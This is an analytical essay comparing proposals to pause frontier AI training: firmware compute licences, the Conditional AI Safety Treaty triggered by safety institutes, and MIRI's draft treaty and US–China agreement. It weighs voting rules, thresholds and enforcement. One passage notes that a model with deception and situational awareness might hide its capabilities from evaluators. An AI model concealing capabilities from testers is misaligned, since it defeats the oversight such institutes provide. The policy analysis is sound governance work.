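An agency's refusal to permit training stops only developers that obey it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues including Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could enforce the refusal through the chips themselves.

Their clearest example is offline licensing. A regulator or treaty body issues a licence that lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations or run for a fixed time. The chip tracks its own usage, and when the allowance runs out, it shuts down or becomes very slow until its owner obtains a new licence. The licence can arrive over a network or on a physical storage device, so the method works even in a data centre with no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later through firmware, the low-level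 software that controls a chip.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at the speed given above would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With weekly licences, the authority would have to renew four times during the run. If the authority learned of a danger just after a renewal, the cluster could still perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a quarter of the run, before the licence expired. Daily licences would cut this to about 3.5% of the run, but a technical fault in the licensing system would shut down lawful work much sooner.

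Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewals could be automatic under normal conditions, with the authority able to refuse when risks are high. This would be convenient, but it brings back the voting problem, because the chips would keep running if the council deadlocked. For training to stop by default, each renewal for a large run would need a fresh decision from the council, or at least from an official it had authorised to refuse.

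A simple count of operations also cannot separate training from serving customers, so refusing to renew the licence would stop both. A hospital or bank that depended on the same data centre could lose its service, and the authority would come under pressure to renew. More advanced hardware might avoid this. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a sealed module in which a second processor monitors everything the AI chip does and issues a digital receipt for its calculations. An inspector could add up the receipts to work out how much computation had gone into a particular model, and the module could stop that model's training at its limit. Nobody has yet built such modules at scale.

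Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these options with two others: a limit on how many chips can work together, and encryption that locks a finished model until a third party supplies a key. The development times below are estimates they took from studies published in 2024.

| Control | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licences in firmware | Within a year | Tampering and forged licences |
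| FLOP caps in sealed hardware | Several years | A developer could split one run into many smaller ones |
| Limits on connecting chips | Under a year | Newer training methods need far less communication between chips |
| Locked models | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

The options that are quickest to introduce are the easiest to evade. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licences as easy to introduce but poor at resisting tampering, and expect that well-resourced actors could get round them. Limits on connecting chips are becoming less effective because DeepMind researchers have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it previously needed. For the next few years, then, a permission system would depend mostly on law and inspection, with firmware as an additional obstacle.

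Governments can also require permission earlier in the supply chain. They could cap the production of advanced chips, license their export, or make cloud providers check the identity and plans of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Only the customer checks could stop a training run on chips already installed. Production quotas and export licences mainly affect how many large runs are possible in later years.

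The thresholds must also be revised over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to meet regularly and regulators to have the power to act quickly on its advice. They suggest setting new thresholds using a broad set of capability tests. For example, if a developer matched the previous best score with a tenth of the computation, the panel would have grounds to lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote, although those thresholds determine which models face extra duties and do not stop anyone from training.

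### An agency that never says yes, or always does

Critics could object that a permission system might become a permanent ban, and Al Ramiah and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this objection. They prefer compute thresholds to capability tests because tests can miss unforeseen kinds of failure. They argue that aviation regulators can calculate risk from long records of accidents, whereas advanced AI is new, opaque and changing quickly. PauseAI similarly warns against relying fully on model evaluations. These are good reasons for caution, but they also leave the agency with little evidence that could justify approval, because applicants cannot guarantee that a model is safe if no test can show it.

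PauseAI acknowledges in its proposal that aligning AI with human intentions may be impossible and concludes that, if so, the world should never train the systems the pause covers. In its organisational charter of March 2026, however, PauseAI (2026) denies that it wants to stop AI development permanently and says the pause would last until binding international safety standards are in place. The two positions are compatible if the standards require proof of safety. But diplomats could agree on some binding standards within a few years, while a proof that superhuman AI is safe might never come. Before signing, a government would want to know whether the pause would end with agreed standards or only with proof of safety.

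Critics also object to the timing. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which offers a rival plan, notes that many people consider PauseAI's global pause politically unpalatable because AGI may still be a long way off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. The exemption for narrow systems would preserve some of those benefits, and ControlAI's licences would let developers that met the safety requirements continue. The remaining loss matters more the further away the danger is. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, in which case a pause that starts too early wastes a year or two. But if the danger is decades away, the world could give up a great deal for little extra safety.

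The agency could also fail in the opposite way, by approving too many training runs. AI companies know more about their models than any regulator, and they have a lot to gain from the agency's decisions. A powerful government might also influence the agency to approve its own companies' runs and delay a rival's. Requiring permission offers no protection in either case, and a permit could make a dangerous run look respectable. PauseAI's main safeguards are its demand for democratic control and the coalition veto, which applies only after training. ControlAI's Phase 1 aims more generally for institutions that do not collapse under rivalry.

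*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes the more drastic step of concentrating most of the world's advanced AI computing in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, which could halt dangerous work by cutting off access. To prevent that organisation from becoming tyrannical, states would keep powers of their own, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. If the organisation were captured, it could not keep a dangerous training run going by itself, but a state could also abuse its power to stop a competitor.

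Dividing control of the licences would be a less dangerous safeguard. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that several parties might have to jointly authorise the release of a locked model, and the same technique could apply to training licences. If five governments each held a key and a licence needed three, no single government could approve a run, and any three could block it. If a licence needed all five, any one government could block every run. Requiring more keys makes the system harder to capture, but it also makes it more likely that no run is ever approved.

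## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a pause triggered by safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let training continue under supervision until public testers found that it had become too dangerous, whereas ControlAI and PauseAI would forbid large training runs until an authority approves them. Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. He wanted a group of countries, including at least the United States and China, to agree in advance to halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control.

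The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in the journal *Science* earlier that year. Someone who makes such a commitment names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to take certain steps if a model has it. Several AI companies already have such policies. Barten wants governments to make the promise instead, and public bodies to decide when it applies. In a podcast interview, transcribed in Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he argued that engineers at AI companies focus almost entirely on making models more capable and also own shares in the companies. He did not think academics were much better placed, since they want to publish first.

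### From threshold to pause

In March 2025, Barten and his co-authors turned the idea into a short list of provisions recommended to future treaty drafters. The list has no numbered articles. Scholefield and colleagues describe how the process would work as follows.

1. AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, decide how to count FLOP towards it, and revise it over time. They may add other measures. The threshold would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models, and no international laboratory is exempt.
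2. Above the threshold, every model undergoes evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Institutes or other public bodies run some of these tests with deep access to the model. At its fullest, this means that they can read its parameters, watch its internal calculations and retrain it. The tests take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve.
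3. Auditors, who may come from accredited private firms, check the developer's security and its management of risk.
4. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.
5. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
6. If they find that it does, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". Each government enforces the pause on its own territory.

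The 2024 article would halt any potentially unsafe training, but the 2025 provisions would pause only the model that the institutes have found dangerous. If the institutes found one company's model dangerous while three rivals were training similar ones, the 2024 wording would probably stop all four companies. Under the 2025 wording, each rival could continue until the institutes had reached a finding on its model. That is fairer to a rival whose model is safer, but it could give the rivals several weeks to overtake the paused company, so every company would have a reason to avoid being tested first.

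The provisions do not explain how a pause ends. Presumably the developer would have to convince the institutes that the risk had become acceptable, because the provisions require this for any model above the threshold. In the podcast, Barten said countries would pause only if alignment had not been "conclusively solved", a condition that the 2025 provisions lack. A solution might therefore end every pause at once. But Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, an online post about the paper, also argued that aligning one powerful system may not be enough, because it might be unable to stop somebody else's unaligned one. If he is right, the institutes should keep judging each model separately even after a breakthrough.

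### Why the paper relies on existing institutes

Most of the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use training compute as a first filter, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, while President Biden's 2023 executive order and a California bill that the governor vetoed both used 10²⁶. Researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or to include later training and the compute a model uses to answer questions. The paper treats finding the best threshold and way of counting compute as a research priority and leaves the decision to the institutes.

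The review found as much disagreement about institutions. Some proposals would create a new agency by treaty. Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and add detailed protocols later, as they did with climate change. Trager and colleagues would have a standards body certify countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Others think any new treaty or agency is unrealistic in the near future and would rather strengthen existing organisations. The Conditional Treaty is a compromise. It would be binding, but institutes that several governments had already set up would do the technical work, so nobody would have to build an agency from scratch. The disadvantage is that governments created those institutes for research and testing, and few people expected their findings to stop a company's training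 run.

### How many institutes must agree

Two sentences in the provisions could lead to opposite results. The first says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and the second says states should pause development if the institutes determine that it does. If testers are unsure, as they may often be, the first sentence implies that the model should not proceed, but the second gives no ground for stopping it. The paper is also inconsistent about who has the authority to pause. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions make states responsible for pausing. On the more natural reading, a finding would oblige a government to act, and the institutes could not give orders to a company.

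Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how many institutes must agree. Barten said in the podcast that people were still discussing whether a network of institutes or one central organisation should decide. He considered this a detail, but such details matter a great deal. Suppose five institutes each have a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous, and that their errors are independent.

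| Institutes needed for a finding | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Three of the five | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

These numbers are invented. The differences would be smaller in practice, because real institutes that use the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes. Still, with equally skilled testers, a halt could be almost certain or quite unlikely, depending on a rule that nobody has written.

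A disagreement between the American and Chinese institutes would be hard to settle by a simple vote, because they would not have the same evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Ziosi and others, who point out that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The rest of the network would have to accept its results. The American institute might clear an American model while its Chinese counterpart, which has seen only a report, objects. If one objection is enough to trigger a pause, the Chinese institute can stop an American company on partial evidence. If both must agree to a pause, the American institute can protect the company. If the home institute decides alone, each country relies on its rival to judge the rival's own developers honestly. The text does not choose among these rules.

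It does not define "unacceptable" either. In Time, Barten suggested that developers could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, "say, 0.002% per year" (one in 50,000), which he described as the level that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper instead cites an American regulator's goal for damage to a reactor's core, one in 10,000, as an example of a quantified limit. The two figures may refer to different kinds of accident, but a treaty would have to pick one and say whether the limit applied to each model or to all of them together. Thirty models that each just met the 0.002% limit could carry a combined risk of up to 0.06% a year, or about 1.2% over 20 years, which is high if the accident is human extinction.

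Nobody can currently measure the risk of losing control of a model anywhere near that precisely. In practice, the institutes would rely on expert judgement and use the number mostly as a guide to how cautious to be.

### The British, American and Chinese institutes

Barten argued in 2024 that because the institutes are public, they are independent of the AI companies. Events since then have shown that the institutes can still depend on the companies for access and on their own governments for money, staff and permission to publish.

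The best-known institute is Britain's, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of a government department and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it has reason to test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Developers might stop cooperating if a bad result could halt a training run, so the treaty's requirement that they submit to audits would have to become national law before the trigger could work.

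A British test from late 2026 shows what an institute can already do. The institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, its most advanced cyberattack exercise, which it had expected to use for several months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute published the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model to the public. OpenAI replied that the testers had used a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

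The testers therefore recognised a sharp rise in a dangerous capability, which is the first thing they have to do under the treaty. It is unclear whether that rise would have justified a pause, because the provisions do not specify whether a model should be judged with or without its safeguards. There is a case for judging it without them, since malicious use is on the treaty's list of risks and a thief who copied the model could remove them. If the main worry is ordinary customers, it makes more sense to judge the protected version. The institute also has to replace the exercise, because a test that one model has solved so easily cannot show how much more dangerous the next one is.

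The institute's findings reach the top of government. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Such findings are currently advice, but under the treaty, one about a particular model might oblige Britain to act.

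The American institute is in a weaker position. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both may be true, but a more influential centre would not help the treaty if the White House could prevent an inconvenient finding.

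ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They include shutting down undesired behaviour, notifying the government and confirming that an AI agent is contained before it resumes work. The last is closer to a rule for ending a pause than anything in the treaty provisions, but all ten are voluntary. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. This would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make its findings independent.

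The two versions of the proposal differ on whether China has a safety institute. Barten listed China in 2024 among the countries with one. Scholefield and colleagues wrote a few months later that it had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Two of those, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also develop models. Before the treaty could start, the Chinese government would have to say which organisation represented China, and other countries would want to know whether that organisation was evaluating its own models.

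### A promise that sceptics could sign

Barten's best argument is that a conditional treaty lets governments sign without first settling whether AI will ever threaten human control, a question they may not agree on until the danger is close. A government that expects no dangerous AI can sign on the assumption that the condition will never be met, while a worried government gets a commitment it can use later. Barten said he saw "no rational reason" for a sceptic to refuse. He admitted that he would hesitate to pause AI now if he had the power, because current models are probably not dangerous enough and further development has large economic benefits.

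The treaty would also address a coordination problem. Each country may be willing to stop only if its rival does, and a mutual pause is easier to arrange before either has a dangerous system in training.

A sceptical government that signed would still have to accept audits, deep access for testers and reports from cloud providers at once, whether or not a dangerous model ever appeared. It might also expect false alarms, particularly if one foreign institute could start a pause. A promise to pause is easier to make before there is any alarm. Once the institutes raised one, the country with the most advanced model would have the most to lose by stopping, and the provisions contain no penalty for a government that refused. A commenter on *New AI safety treaty paper out!* made the related point that dominant countries have also been reluctant to give up their advantages in climate negotiations.

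### Whether the warning would come in time

MIRI rejects waiting for a finding of danger, arguing in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's Technical Governance Team is nevertheless working on proposals for governments that only want to keep the option of a later shutdown open.

The paper itself supplies much of the evidence for this worry. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations reliable and comprehensive, and that slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Testers look for capabilities that include deception and situational awareness, and a model with both might hide its other capabilities.

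Tests can also make a safe model look dangerous. Luca Righetti, whose work the paper discusses, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He recommends tests that would persuade politicians and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a quiz. However, it could take months to recruit the volunteers, run the experiment and analyse the results, and the provisions do not require training to stop in the meantime.

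Scholefield and colleagues would supplement weak tests with security and governance audits and with safety cases. Such audits are well established in other dangerous industries and do not depend on predicting what a model will do. Safety cases can use whatever evidence is available and become stricter as the science improves. These measures would probably catch a careless developer, but would be less useful against a careful one whose model had an ability nobody had thought to test for.

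The paper concedes that people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, and it recommends compulsory incident reporting so that smaller accidents are noticed. Barten hopes that models will become more capable gradually, so that experts and the public grow more cautious as the danger becomes visible, but he accepts that very fast progress would be "quite dangerous". In Time, he warned that a single technical breakthrough might make AGI possible within a few months of training, and concluded that the treaty has to be in place before then. In that case, the institutes might have only one or two rounds of testing to notice the change, agree on what it meant and persuade a government to act.

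## MIRI's treaty of September 2025: an elected council and a new agency

MIRI published its first draft treaty online in September 2025 to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The treaty bans the largest training runs from the start and puts medium-sized runs under a new international agency, so it does not depend on testers noticing the danger in time.

Members of the US Congress had asked MIRI for concrete proposals, and its technical governance team wrote this draft for a future in which world leaders already accept the danger. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls it "a starting point, not an ending point" and acknowledges that the drafters, who are not policy experts, may have made "foolish mistakes". Some of the gaps described below are probably oversights.

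*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version of the treaty, with sixteen articles, an agency called the IAIA, and monitoring for any group of chips faster than about eight H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100 chip). The published treaty has fifteen articles and starts monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. The quotations and article numbers below come from the copy online on 9 April 2026, which has the same voting rules as the September 2025 version. Two months after the treaty was first published, MIRI issued a separate agreement in which the United States and China decide by unanimous consensus.

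### The agency and its council

Article III of MIRI's treaty establishes the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which has three organs. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The Technical Secretariat is the expert staff, headed by a Director-General who serves a four-year term, renewable once. Its divisions track chips, check how their owners use them, control research and collect intelligence from governments.

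The Executive Council sits between them and has 15 members. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The Conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, spread fairly across the world's regions, and half of those seats are up for election each year. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The Council appoints the Director-General, oversees the Secretariat and approves its recommendations.

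| Council decision | Rule | Votes needed if all 15 vote | Votes that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Find a violation and choose a remedy | Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Keep an emergency change beyond 30 days | Majority of those present and voting | 8 | 8 |
| Exempt an activity from the training limits | Two thirds | 10 | 6 |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Two thirds | 10 | 6 |

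Article IV sets the two-thirds rule for exemptions. Article III requires a majority for all other Council decisions. Two thirds of the Council must be present for any vote.

MIRI has not written the annex that would set out the details of the seats. A permanent member of the Security Council might refuse to join the treaty, and the articles do not settle whether its seat would stay empty. They also do not specify how many ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force.

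### Could the United States or China lose a vote on its own territory?

If China suspected that an American company was training a forbidden model at an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection, which is carried out at short notice. MIRI's *Article X* requires credible information and the approval of a majority of the Council. The United States could vote, because the draft does not bar a state from voting on its own case, but it would need seven other members to defeat the request. Even with Britain and France on its side, it would need five elected members. China, with Russia's support, would need six elected members to approve the inspection.

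The ten elected states hold exactly two thirds of the votes, so they could also replace the Director-General against the wishes of all five permanent members. The permanent members need three elected states to win an ordinary vote. Countries with few AI chips would therefore hold the deciding votes in a dispute between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They might judge the evidence more fairly than either rival would, but the United States and China have little reason to give them that power.

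An outvoted government would still have ways to resist. Ten members must be present for a vote, so the United States and five allies could block one by staying away, without penalty under the draft. A more serious weakness is that the inspected state must approve the inspectors. The ISIA keeps lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to accept those names in advance. If a government could reject them after the vote, it would nearly have a veto over the inspection.

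The host state must grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call for an inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, but the Council can change that limit by majority vote.

Inspections only produce evidence, but if the Council then finds a violation, it can restrict the state's AI activities, require it to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. In *Article XI*, its commentary on dispute resolution, MIRI adds that the Council could take a case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where the five permanent members would regain their vetoes.

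### Pausing a run that the treaty permits

Article IV of MIRI's treaty requires states to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. They must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, with all its training code and an estimate of its size, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. Runs below 10²² FLOP are not subject to oversight.

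MIRI's *Article II* avoids the 32-bit loophole in Miotti and Wasil's treaty by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher. It also treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which has a lower limit. Developers could still run those older models for customers, whereas Miotti and Wasil would ban possession of any model above their threshold.

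If the ISIA does not respond to a report within 30 days, the run is automatically approved. The ISIA can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so it can delay a run for months without refusing it. A state can appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay. The ISIA can also refuse a run outright if it does not get enough access to the data.

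During an approved training run, the agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause of that run or of a "class of training runs" until it considers them safe. Such a pause is the treaty's most direct emergency halt. It has no time limit, and Article IV does not require a vote to order one.

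It also does not name the organ that gives the order. The Secretariat would most likely give it, because its staff would do the monitoring, and in that case the Director-General could pause a run without asking any government. A state could argue that "the ISIA" includes the Council, and that a pause therefore needs eight votes, because Article III requires a majority for the Council's decisions. The two readings would give opposite results if the Council were divided, so this is one of the first sentences negotiators would have to rewrite.

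If the Director-General does hold the power, a developer that wants to resume must persuade the same official who stopped it. The draft provides an appeal against slow reviews but none against a pause. A Council majority might try to overrule the pause as part of its oversight of the Secretariat, but the text does not clearly allow this. The only certain remedy is to recall the Director-General, which takes ten votes.

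### What the Director-General may do alone for 30 days

Article III does assign another emergency power to a specific official, the Director-General. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which a group of chips comes under monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days.

Lowering the cap could stop many runs at once. If a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP showed that models of that size had become dangerous, the Director-General could lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. Every larger run in progress would then be over the limit. Article IV requires a government that discovers such a run to report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. The text does not explicitly address runs that were lawful when they began, and it has no exception for them.

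To keep the lower cap, the Director-General first seeks consensus in the Council. If there is none after 24 hours, the members vote. A tie defeats the change. If only the minimum of ten members attend and all of them vote, six votes are enough to pass it. If the Council rejects the change or fails to meet, the old cap returns after 30 days. Those who want to continue the halt must therefore find the votes, whereas after a pause order, those who want to end it must do so.

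Because of this difference, the Director-General could get round the limit by pausing a "class of training runs", which could cover every run above 10²³ FLOP and would not lapse after a month. The Director-General might also reissue the emergency change on day 31, since Article III does not forbid it. MIRI does not discuss either possibility. If a Council majority of only eight objected, it would again be two votes short of the ten needed for a recall.

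### Switching off chips and stopping research

The ISIA can also stop computation without any evidence that a model is dangerous. Under Article VII, it continuously monitors chip use in declared data centres. If it judges that the available methods cannot rule out prohibited training, the owner must power off the hardware, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off.

This could be the broadest halt power in the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so data centres would need either permanent on-site inspectors or a shutdown until remote monitoring improves. The agency also has milder options that would spare customers, such as limiting the connections between chips so that they can still run models to answer questions but cannot easily train a large model together.

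These powers depend on the agency knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, states must move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. A hidden group of exactly 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the danger comes from someone secretly combining many small groups. MIRI considered starting with the largest data centres, but worried that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Scher thought inspectors could find the big centres fairly easily but was much less sure about the small ones.

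A factory must stop making AI chips while the ISIA cannot track its output. The Secretariat's research division, to which every state sends a representative, can ban work on more efficient training methods or better AI chips, because either would weaken the cap. Scher called checking compliance with such a ban one of the plan's weak points, and the ban would be difficult to enforce against a few people working with ordinary computers.

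### Force without a prior vote

As a last resort, Article XII of MIRI's treaty allows Protective Actions, which are cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military attack on the facilities involved. Any member state may take them alone if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty. It must first try sanctions and other measures, except in an emergency. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can treat an unjustified one as a violation.

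The treaty's definitions make this power wider than it first appears. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, rather than as AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Article II also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. A state that found an unauthorised run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore not have to prove what the developer intended, but it would still have to show that its response was necessary and proportionate.

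Article XII also applies to countries outside the treaty, on the basis of the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many lawyers would object, because Article 51 applies when an armed attack occurs. Member states promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but nobody could rely on that promise after an airstrike on an American or Chinese data centre.

### Changing the rules and leaving

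MIRI's *Article XIV* separates technical changes from amendments. The Secretariat can change definitions and methods of implementation if a majority of the Council agrees. Changes to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules need an amendment, which any one member state can block. If the Council recommends an amendment, a member state that does not respond within 90 days is counted as accepting it. Any other member could therefore stop the United States from giving itself a veto, and a majority could not take away the United States' seat without its consent.

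MIRI says in its commentary that it made amendments difficult partly to resist pressure to relax the thresholds, but the thresholds can be changed through the easier procedure. Eight votes could raise the cap for everyone if the Secretariat proposed it, while an exemption for a single medical project needs ten votes and the Director-General's judgement that it is safe. An opponent could argue that a large increase changes the purpose of Article IV and so requires an amendment, but the draft does not specify who would resolve that dispute.

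An outvoted state can leave under MIRI's *Article XV* by giving 12 months' notice, twice the period in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. During that year it must surrender or disable its monitored chips and its equipment for making more, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. These terms make leaving a poor way to restart a halted run, but a government determined to leave might keep its chips. MIRI itself cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. For countries that want more assurance, MIRI suggests an option not included in the treaty text: American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's data centres, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's.

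## MIRI's agreement of November 2025: the United States and China decide together

MIRI dropped the elected council within two months. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a second draft, under which the United States and China jointly run the arrangement and either can block the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fifteen articles, the limits on training and the Director-General's power to change those limits for 30 days in an emergency. But several of the halt powers work quite differently with only two voters.

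MIRI's agreement is the most detailed of the drafts, with notes on the reasons for each article and an appendix on how to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues also published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, and MIRI's technical governance blog lists no newer version up to September. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon. They say that the political will does not yet exist and that many of the numbers are best guesses.

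### From fifteen members to two

The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, so Scher and colleagues think no agreement can work without both. They also argue that a small council can change the rules faster than a large one, and that each government will want to check on the other with its own intelligence service. The new agency, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), therefore does less than the agency proposed in September. It sets technical rules, coordinates inspections and collects information, while the two governments do much of the verification.

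A halt by the United States and China alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others were free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore aims to bind nearly all governments, although only two make the decisions.

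| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, no vetoes | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Meetings of all member states | At least once a year, with one vote each | A review conference every three years |
| Permission for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
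| Exemptions from the limits | Ten council votes | The CTB decides, unless either member vetoes |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of those voting | Both members |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | The CTB passes everything to both governments |
| Amendments | Any member state can block | The two council members decide |
| Budget | All member states pay | Council members pay |

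Of the changes in the November text, the new amendment rule hurts other countries most. The United States and China can amend any article, and the amendment takes effect once both agree. A country that objects can leave, but only on the terms set in the September text, which include giving up its monitored chips. The change of name from "treaty" to "agreement" probably matters less, since governments can bind themselves under any title.

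The text calls the United States and China the initial members of the Council but has no procedure for admitting others. Presumably both would have to agree. Each new member would bring another veto, so the founders would have practical and selfish reasons to keep the Council small.

Even the appointment of the CTB's Director-General requires the agreement of both governments. If they cannot settle on a candidate, the post stays empty, and the draft names no deputy who could use the emergency power. Either government could cause such a vacancy by refusing to renew an appointment.

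### The limits on training

The thresholds are the same as in September. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and it requires permission for any smaller run above 10²² FLOP.

Scher and colleagues limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though they would rather limit the abilities themselves. They set the cap a little below the models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their developers had released the parameters for anyone to download. It is too late to stop people using those models, but governments can still prevent large modifications to them, which is the purpose of the lower limit on post-training.

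The draft applies each limit to a single run and has no rule for adding runs together. On a literal reading, a developer could post-train an old model a hundred times, each time just below 10²² FLOP, and never need permission, even though the total would be nearly ten times the post-training cap. Inspectors at the data centre would probably notice, and a lawyer could argue that the hundred runs were really one, but it would be easier to add a rule for this to the draft.

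The cap also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. MIRI later published an analysis suggesting that the factor might be as high as 60 a year for developers matching abilities that others have already reached.

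The November draft bans research into more efficient training. To support the ban, it requires any training run above 10²² FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. An unlisted method in a developer's code would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

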